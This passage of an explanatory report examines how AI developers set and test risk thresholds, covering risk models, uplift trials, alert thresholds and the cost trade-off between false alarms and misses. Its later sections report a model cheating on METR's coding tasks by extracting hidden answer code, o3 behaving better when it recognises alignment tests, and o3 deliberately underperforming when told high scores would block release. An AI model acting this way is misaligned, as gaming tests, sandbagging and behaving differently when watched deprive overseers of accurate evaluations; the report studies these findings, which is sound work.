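These estimates came mostly from language models simulating experts. Nine human specialists, out of 43 invited, assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, which required about 50 estimates from each person in two rounds. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. After the risk model combined the inputs, the estimate of how much AI increases the damage could be more than ten times higher with the humans' numbers than with the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise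 against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Simulated experts can also overestimate risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared their estimates with those of human panels on the chance that a language model would help someone develop malware. For one level of ability, the simulated experts put the chance at 51–61% and the humans put it at 30–39%. The human estimates may be wrong too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, regards human specialists as the most valid source of estimates, but says they are scarce and that different groups of them disagree. Nobody has yet found a way to check either kind of estimate against real events.

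*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares an estimate of harm with a limit. It starts from annual cybercrime losses of about $500 billion worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. The limit is $1 billion, a figure from California's AI law. The law applies that figure to single incidents, so the paper treats it only as a rough guide to acceptable annual harm.

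The estimate scales with the starting figure, so the added harm could plausibly range from roughly $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the low end is far above the $1 billion limit, so the uncertainty that changed the decision in the invented example makes no difference here. The uncertainty does matter for restricted access. To stay below the limit, the developer would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. Whether limiting access to vetted users achieves this depends on how well the developer checks them.

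This result is still weaker than the range suggests. Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for the attackers' success rates and the effects of different kinds of access. They also counted no benefit to defenders, although AI can help find and repair weaknesses. They tested part of this assumption by removing all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, which left about $18 billion in added harm. If AI also helped defenders stop more sophisticated intrusions, Anterola and colleagues would have to reconsider their conclusion.

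The dollar estimate helps explain why the capability threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues matters, but they did not use it to set the threshold. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, often enough to show that its success rate is above zero. Earlier models never finished the attack, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They chose this threshold because it marks a visible change in ability and is hard to dispute, and they would keep it even if someone revised the harm figures.

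### Where the numbers run out

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a comparable threshold for biological weapons. Analysts can correct a cyber model against records of real breaches, but successful, sophisticated biological attacks are almost unknown in modern times. They therefore have to rely on expert judgement for the number of attempts, their chance of success and the resulting deaths.

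AI models already help a great deal with planning such an attack. The harder stages include obtaining materials, preparing the agent for use and spreading it. Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate, as a range, how much AI helps at each of these stages. A model could then cross the threshold if an estimate near the top of the combined range showed that it multiplied the chance of success by a set factor, such as two. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates needed for this.

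A multiplier has the weakness that Koessler and colleagues identify in relative measures of risk. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success adds far less danger than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance. Without an estimate of the starting risk, a developer can measure how much a model helps but can't judge whether the resulting harm is acceptable.

Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the specific harms of automated AI research because nothing like it has happened before. They instead propose a limit on speed, which an AI model would cross if it caused AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months or more. They took this limit from companies' existing thresholds, so it reflects what the companies are willing to accept rather than a calculation of harm.

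### Thresholds that name the outcome

A developer can also write the harm into the threshold itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks. As Anterola and colleagues note, a model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers would use it. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the harm that matters, but the company can apply it only with a risk model like those above, and outsiders would have to check the risk model's assumptions as well as the test results.

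OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This definition can't serve as a risk threshold because it doesn't include a probability. A developer that wanted to prevent such harm would still have to decide what chance of it is acceptable, such as 1% or 0.001%, and over what period.

The definition also excludes large harms below its minimum, such as an attack that killed 500 people or cost $50 billion. It would exclude the $68 billion in added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated, nearly three-quarters of which comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware. Even if such losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars, they might not meet OpenAI's separate requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The definition also omits harms that people don't measure mainly in deaths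 or money, such as discrimination or the loss of political freedom.

Some of these exclusions are defensible. Koessler and colleagues think limits on developers are most justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company, such as one that builds a product on the model, could be held accountable. A pause is also a poor response to harms that build up slowly from many uses. But excluding an attack that kills 500 people is harder to defend on these grounds, since it would be as sudden and irreversible as one that kills 5,000.

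*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) is much broader, also covering discrimination, manipulation and mass job losses. For some of these, it recommends restricting certain uses or requiring more protection, but not necessarily stopping development.

Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety because risk estimates are so unreliable. For biological and similar weapons, they would set the threshold where a model becomes "substantially" more useful to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. By "substantially" they mean by more than a detectable amount, and they want developers to act before the increase in risk becomes severe. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to a human expert's ability, because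 users could remove the safeguards and the developer could never recall the model.

In the invented example, a similarly cautious developer would plan for 200 groups and set its limit at a success rate of 1.1 in 10,000. This caution is sensible when an error could kill thousands, but it will also stop more safe models. The Berkeley recommendations give little help deciding how much caution is too much. They treat intolerable risks as ones that no benefit could justify. But even an absolute limit has to include a probability, because a developer can rarely reduce the chance of a disaster to zero.

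### Why the estimates inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues see three advantages in starting from a risk threshold. It is based on harm to society, while a capability threshold may be set for an ability that turns out to be harmless. It lets a company compare different dangers on the same scale, so that it doesn't unknowingly accept far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. It also lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, as long as they keep the risk below the threshold.

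Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. General-purpose models also have too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences, so regulators would have to decide which consequences a developer must answer for. Choosing the limit requires hard moral judgements too, such as how much to value a human life. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

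A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the invented example, a developer that wanted to release its model could argue for 2 groups of attackers instead of 20, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single person can easily steer the total. They also suggest that regulators check the results or require outside assessors.

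For these reasons, they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lenient according to its risk model, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings large benefits. It should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards in case one fails. When a model's estimated risk exceeds the risk threshold, the company could notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release, or it could run more tests with outside evaluators.

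## How well can tests show that a line has been crossed?

Tests can often show that a model is well below a capability threshold, but they rarely settle whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a single test is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a biological threshold, and it is unclear which combination of evidence would. Developers therefore collect several kinds of evidence and make a judgement. Some sources of error lead them to miss dangerous models, and others cause false alarms.

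### From the threshold to the verdict

A developer starts with a threshold in words, such as "meaningful" help to novices. It picks a proxy, a test that stands in for the ability, and runs it. People then decide what the score means, and errors can enter at every step.

The wording of the thresholds makes them hard to test. The Frontier Model Forum found that all its members' biological thresholds used a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining it. The companies also measured a model's help against different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon used whatever was then publicly available. If the baseline moves, each new model may seem to add little because other tools have also improved, even while the absolute danger grows. A fixed year avoids this problem, but the comparison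 becomes less realistic over time.

Proxies usually test something easier than the real task. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could help someone cause harm. Outside experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological scenarios found that it might save trained users time, but that the benefit to less trained users was minimal and sometimes negative.

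Other tests come closer to the real task but cost more. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with or without the model, and researchers compare the results. Uplift studies suit thresholds about novices particularly well, because a novice may not notice the model's mistakes or know what to ask next.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

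OpenAI and Google both start with cheaper tests and use an alert threshold to decide which models need closer study. At OpenAI, the advisory group may conclude that a model is below High without a deep dive if no score reaches its indicative threshold. The indicative thresholds therefore need to be low, because a miss may end the investigation, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary deep dive.

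Models improve between assessments, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as another reason to set the alert threshold below the real one. The alert is meant to warn that a model may reach a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold, before the next full assessment. Suppose the real threshold corresponds to 80% on some test, scores rise by 5 percentage points a month, and the next assessment is three months away. The alert would have to be set at 65% or lower. It should be lower still if testers might find better ways to draw out the model's abilities in the meantime.

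Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes this margin too small. It may also update an alert threshold that a model has reached, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold. This makes sense when the original alert was too sensitive, but a company that raises the threshold every time a model reaches it no longer has a dependable margin.

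Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks in November 2025. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The two sets do little to show where that level lies, because the older one was almost too easy to measure further progress and the newer one was too hard to measure any.

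The history of Google's biological alert is harder to interpret. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored higher on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Between the two models, Google revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm. The revision may well have improved the threshold, but because of it, outsiders can't take the missing alert as a sign that the newer model was less capable.

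### Why a score can be too low or too high

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability, so OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on ability. If testers miss an ability that a determined attacker could draw out, they have under-elicited the model, and the developer may release it by mistake. How hard testers should try depends partly on how the developer plans to release the model. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, for example, its testers should also consider retraining the model, since an attacker could do the same.

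Google treats AI research as an exception. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does itself, so it may also use its own progress as evidence. A company has no comparable record for weapons and cyberattacks.

The lower bound applies to the model's ability, not to the harm that follows from it. A biology test can understate what a model knows and still overstate how much that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory, which is how easy proxies produce false alarms.

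Contamination, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, also usually makes scores too high. It can also contribute to a missed crossing if reviewers dismiss a real ability as memorisation or the model recognises the test and behaves differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that one OpenAI model often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before. These claims are only weak evidence of contamination, because the model may have invented the memories.

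### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

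All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. They then worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people achieved in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but the trial could also easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

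Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they added the analysis afterwards to make up for the low completion rates.

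Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success, as in the invented example of 20 groups of attackers. The best estimate, 1.42, is below that threshold, but the interval extends above it. The developer would release the model if its policy was to pause only on good evidence of a doubling, but would hold it back until better safeguards were ready if its policy was to release only on good evidence against one. The second policy resembles the proposal by Anterola and colleagues to use the upper end of the estimated range.

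A larger trial could narrow the interval. By a rough calculation, it would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Such a trial would be expensive and would still test only the models available when it began.

The trial may also overstate or understate the danger. Participants practised separate tasks and didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, as real attackers would. But attackers could also have more than eight weeks, more skill with AI and better models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

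The trial shows that strong benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a novice will achieve in a laboratory, which supports treating those scores as a reason for closer study. It provides much weaker evidence about whether a model released in late 2026 has crossed the line.

### One model with three scores

Software tests are faster and cheaper than laboratory trials, but their results can depend heavily on how the tester scores them. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

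Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
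| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable.

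A company with a threshold of 50 hours would find Sol below it by the first method and above it by the other two. The company should therefore choose the method before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to pick the one that permits release. The right method also depends on the danger the threshold covers. A stolen answer is not evidence that a model can automate research, but for a threshold about cyberattacks, finding a way into hidden files might itself be the ability that matters.

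METR still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. This is reasonable evidence, but a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it, and OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied the other scores. OpenAI could also review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

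### Models that recognise a test

A further problem with safeguard thresholds that concern a model's behaviour is that the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025. They used alignment tests, which give a model a chance to lie, break rules or hide what it is doing.

During part of o3's training, before safety training began, OpenAI trained the model to solve difficult tasks. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

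The researchers also edited the model's reasoning to see whether this awareness affected its behaviour. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, explains that the model covertly broke rules more often when they removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks. At least some of the good behaviour in the tests therefore depended on the model's belief that it was being tested.

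Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to about 8%, which would rarely change a decision. But if it recognises 90% of them without writing it down, the measured rate falls to 1%. The written remarks are therefore less worrying than the possibility that models recognise many more tests than they remark on.

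The finding is less directly relevant to capability thresholds, because the share of reasoning that mentioned an alignment test stayed at zero on capability tests throughout this stage of training. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a broader category, reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, increased on both kinds of test.

One of their experiments closely resembles a pause threshold. The researchers told the model that a score above a certain level would block its release, then checked whether it underperformed on purpose. The model did so in 1.7% of attempts at the end of the training stage, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released did so in 10.8%. The scenario was artificial, but a real capability threshold creates the same incentive, since a high score can delay a release. OpenAI's rule is to use a cautious upper estimate when a model underperforms on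 purpose, but this helps only if testers notice the underperformance.

One possible response is to repeat behavioural tests while suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers weakened internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then remarked less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. A developer could require the model to behave acceptably under these conditions before releasing it. But Hobbhahn worries that any method of reducing awareness might only make that awareness harder to detect.

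METR has a similar concern about misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A test that found no misbehaviour would then be ambiguous unless outsiders could also examine how the company had trained and monitored the model.

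Developers have begun to address the possibility that models recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on both in its assessment of weapons risks. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence is mixed on whether this affects the results.

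### When doubt counts as a crossing

Anthropic says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. They pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

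A developer needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google labels a model "cannot rule out" if the evidence doesn't show that it is below a critical level, and then applies protections accordingly. The company includes a safety margin for the limits of its tests and its analysis of possible attacks. Anthropic has similarly added safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

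The main advantage of the "cannot rule out" rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a company had to act only on clear evidence of danger, it could avoid a pause by testing badly. Under this rule, poor tests lead to more safeguards, so the company has a reason to pay for better tests. The rule also provides protection while slow studies are under way, and the company can lift the label if later evidence is reassuring, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

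The main drawback of acting on doubt alone is more false alarms. Filters meant to stop weapon-makers can also block legitimate biologists, and a developer may delay a release to add safeguards that the model never needed. How much this matters depends on the required response. Anthropic found the burden of introducing its ASL-3 protections reasonable, so doubt alone can more easily justify them. The same rule would impose a far greater burden at OpenAI's Critical level, where the response is to halt development.

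The label also becomes less informative as models improve. Once a company can't rule out danger for any of its new models, the label no longer separates a model near the threshold from one far beyond it, so the company needs a higher threshold that its tests can still rule out. Google may be approaching this point, since thezvi reports that it could not rule out several thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty justified its own safeguards but made a weak case for industry-wide action.

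No test can remove all doubt, so a company that adopts the rule must also decide what counts as ruling something out. For example, the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues probably rules out a threefold increase in novices' success but not a twofold one. The company should therefore state in advance what size of effect it needs to rule out and with how much confidence.

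## How should a false alarm be weighed against a miss?

The amount of doubt about a model that justifies a pause depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the simplest case, a single decision-maker counts the harms and benefits to everyone. This person doesn't know whether the model is dangerous but can estimate the probability that it is.

### The break-even probability

Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. If the model is dangerous with probability p, releasing it has an expected cost of p × M, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Pausing is cheaper when

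p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side, F/(F + M), is the break-even probability. In an invented example, a needless pause costs $200 million and a miss costs $19.8 billion. The break-even probability is then 0.2/(0.2 + 19.8), or 1%, so the decision-maker should pause if the chance of danger is above 1%. The break-even probability always equals 1/(1 + M/F), where M/F is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, which is 99 in this example.

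The harm of a false alarm, F, is how much worse it is to pause a safe model than to release it, so it includes whatever users would have gained from the model during the pause, such as faster medical research. The harm of a miss, M, is how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to pause it. A decision-maker who leaves out the benefits of release will set F too low and pause too often.

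The same formula applies to any choice between two actions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual order of offers to patients. In its main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in that order counts as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out. The kidney should therefore stay only if the probability that staying is right is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

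How much worse a miss is than a false alarm also determines how much evidence a developer needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who counts an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Clean test results would have to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify release. The paper calculates that this takes at least 915 tests if an unsafe model would do harm in 1 test out of 100, and 92,097 if it would do so in 1 out of 10,000. Current practice could comfortably reach the lower number but not the higher one. A regulator can therefore easily weigh misses so heavily that no realistic amount of testing would justify release.

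### Overlapping scores

Signal detection theory connects a test's score to the probability that the break-even rule needs. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and in 1966 the psychologists David Green and John Swets used it to study how people perceive faint signals.

The theory assumes that safe models' scores spread around one average and dangerous models' scores around a higher one. The two spreads overlap, so some safe models score higher than some dangerous ones. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, notes that when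 an algorithm rates how dangerous airline passengers might be, the scores of safe and dangerous passengers will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

The separation, d, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread within a group). A test with a larger d makes fewer mistakes overall. With a given test, a developer can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up whenever the probability of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and falsely alarm 20% of healthy women. If they lower the limit to 2%, they might catch 95% of cancers but falsely alarm 50% of healthy women.

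Researchers draw this trade-off as a curve that plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of safe cases wrongly stopped at every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off moves the decision-maker along the curve, while a better test raises the whole curve. Two people can therefore agree about how good a test is and still disagree about when to pause.

### A worked example

In this fictional example, safe models score 0 on average and dangerous models score 1.5. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart (d = 1.5). One model in ten is dangerous, and a miss is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

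The best cut-off is the score at which the probability of danger, given that score, equals the break-even probability. The decision-maker can find it in three steps:

1. Before the test, the odds that the model is safe are 90 to 10, or 9.
2. A score of x is more common among dangerous models than among safe ones by a factor of e^(dx − d²/2). This factor measures how strongly the score points to danger.
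3. Pausing is cheaper once the factor exceeds b, which equals the odds that the model is safe multiplied by F/M. Here b is 9 × 1/99, or 1/11.

Setting the factor equal to b and solving for x gives the cut-off:

x = d/2 + ln(b)/d = 0.75 − 2.40/1.5 ≈ −0.85.

The decision-maker should pause the release of any model that scores −0.85 or higher. This threshold misses only 0.9% of the dangerous models, but it holds back 80% of the safe ones.

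We can check that such a low cut-off makes sense by counting models. In an example with 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Near the cut-off, lowering it enough to catch one more dangerous model would also hold back about 99 more safe ones. Since one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the benefit and harm cancel out, and moving the cut-off in either direction brings no gain.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% are dangerous, the odds that a model is safe are 99 to 1, and b is 99/99, or 1. Since ln(1) is zero, the cut-off is 0.75, halfway between the averages for safe and dangerous models, and the test misclassifies 23% of each group.

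The table adds two cases. It gives the total loss per 1,000 models, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 99. The last column shows the loss if the decision-maker had no test and either paused every model or released every model, whichever gave the lower loss.

| Share dangerous | Separation | Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Cost with test | Cost without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
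| 10% | 1.5 | −0.85 | 80% | 0.9% | 815 | 900 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 449 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.1% | 79% | 89 | 99 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.70 | 24% | 1.1% | 324 | 900 |

### When a model has to earn its release

When 10% of models are dangerous, an untested model's chance of being dangerous is ten times the break-even probability of 1%. The developer should therefore pause by default and release the model only if the test result reduces the odds of danger by a factor of at least 11, from 1:9 to 1:99. A score of 0, the average for a safe model, still leaves a 3.5% chance of danger, so the developer should hold the model back.

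This is the strongest justification for treating a model as dangerous when tests "cannot rule out" danger, as Google does. The rule makes sense if the probability of danger was above the break-even point before testing. If it was below, release is the default and the developer needs evidence to justify a pause. When 0.1% of models are dangerous, the best cut-off lets 79% of the dangerous ones through. A lower cut-off would catch more of them, but the extra false alarms would do more harm than the misses it prevented.

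A test is most useful when the initial probability is close to break-even, because a result is then most likely to change the decision. At 1%, the test in the example cuts the combined loss from false alarms and misses by more than half. At 10%, it cuts that loss by less than a tenth, since the decision-maker still pauses most models. A sharper test would help much more than a different cut-off. Doubling the separation to 3 reduces the false alarm rate from 80% to 24% while barely changing the miss rate. Developers that find their losses from false alarms too high therefore have a good reason to spend more on testing.

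Nobody has the data this method needs. Doctors can check a diagnosis through surgery or years of follow-up, but AI developers have released few models close to the thresholds and rarely learn whether a pause was a false alarm. The share of models that are dangerous, and how far their scores differ from those of safe models, are therefore judgements, and real scores may not follow bell-shaped curves. The example still shows which judgements matter. Assuming that 10% of models are dangerous instead of 1% raises the false-alarm rate from 23% to 80%, even when everyone agrees on the test and on how bad each kind of error is.

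### When people dispute the probability

Before looking for another method, a decision-maker should check whether the dispute over the probability of danger affects the decision. If the break-even probability is 1%, someone who puts the danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% should both pause. The dispute matters only if some estimates are above 1% and others are below it.

The break-even formula is harder to apply to extreme losses. If a miss might kill a large part of humanity, someone could reasonably judge it a million times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even probability would then be about one in a million, and neither tests nor experts can distinguish a risk that small from zero. Developers following the formula would pause nearly every model, and their decisions would depend almost entirely on one guess about how bad a miss would be.

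One alternative is to cap the miss rate. The decision-maker decides what share of dangerous models may get through and then keeps false alarms as low as this limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Swets and colleagues say it may suit cases where people can name an acceptable error rate and consider anything higher intolerable.

With the original test, a cap of 1% on misses gives a cut-off of −0.83 and again holds back about 80% of safe models. The decision-maker can set this cap without estimating the share of dangerous models or how bad each error is, but the cap still implies assumptions about both. If 10% of models are dangerous, the cap is the best choice only if a miss is about 96 times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.1% are dangerous, the ratio must be about 10,600. Anyone who proposes a cap should work out the implied ratio and consider whether they believe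 it.

Some developers already use simple caps. xAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. These limits apply to a model's answers, so they don't show what share of dangerous models would pass. The framework also lets xAI weigh risks against benefits. For example, xAI might release a model to trusted parties despite a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks if this would help defenders more than attackers.

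Another alternative is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Without a test, the largest possible regret is F (the loss from a false alarm) for pausing and M (the loss from a miss) for releasing. Under this rule, a developer would therefore pause whenever M is larger than F, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which few people would accept.

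Minimax regret is less extreme when the decision-maker has a test. In the example, it gives a cut-off of −0.90, which holds back 82% of safe models and misses 0.8% of dangerous ones. Minimizing expected loss would give the same cut-off if about 11% of models were dangerous. Minimax regret is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea how common dangerous models are, but a poor one for someone with good evidence that they are rare.

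Expected cost seems the better starting point when people can give even rough ranges for the probability and the costs, because calculating it makes them state their assumptions. A cap is more useful as a backstop against irrecoverable losses, where a small error in the estimates might be fatal.

### What drug regulators do

Drug regulators face a similar choice. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, which resembles a miss, or reject one that works, which resembles a false alarm. They have long capped the chance of the first error. The usual standard in the United States limits an ineffective drug's chance of passing a trial to 2.5%, whatever the disease.

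*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the limits that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has no good treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains how the harm assigned to each error produces these results. They rated the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on the death and disability it causes. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They rated the side effects of treatment at 0.07 for every disease. By these ratings, rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it does somewhat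 less harm. They also assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working before the trial.

The cut-off formula from the worked example closely reproduces their results. Their best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, which gives a separation of about 2.8 between effective and ineffective drugs. With even odds and a cost ratio of ten, the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.60, and they report 0.587.

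The study found that the 2.5% limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases and too lenient for the other five. By its calculations, the limit is right in standard trials for a disease with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 that affects about 15,000 to 25,000 Americans, which is milder and rarer than almost any of the 25.

Likewise, one error limit is unlikely to suit AI dangers that differ greatly in severity. A developer that accepts the same miss rate for cyberattacks and engineered pandemics is probably too strict about one or too lenient about the other. The drug limits themselves don't carry over to AI. Health agencies record how much harm each disease does, but nobody has comparable figures for the harms of AI. Patients who take a risky drug also stand to benefit from it, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

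Regulators have been slow to move away from fixed limits. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2010 on medical device trials that combine new data with earlier evidence, but offered none for drugs until 2026. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first approach to trial design in the new guidance is still to fix the rate at which ineffective drugs pass. One practical advantage of a fixed limit is that a company can't argue for a looser one by changing its estimate of the benefits.

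### A short pause to learn more

Besides releasing a model or holding it back until stronger safeguards are ready, the decision-maker could pause briefly, run a better test and then decide.

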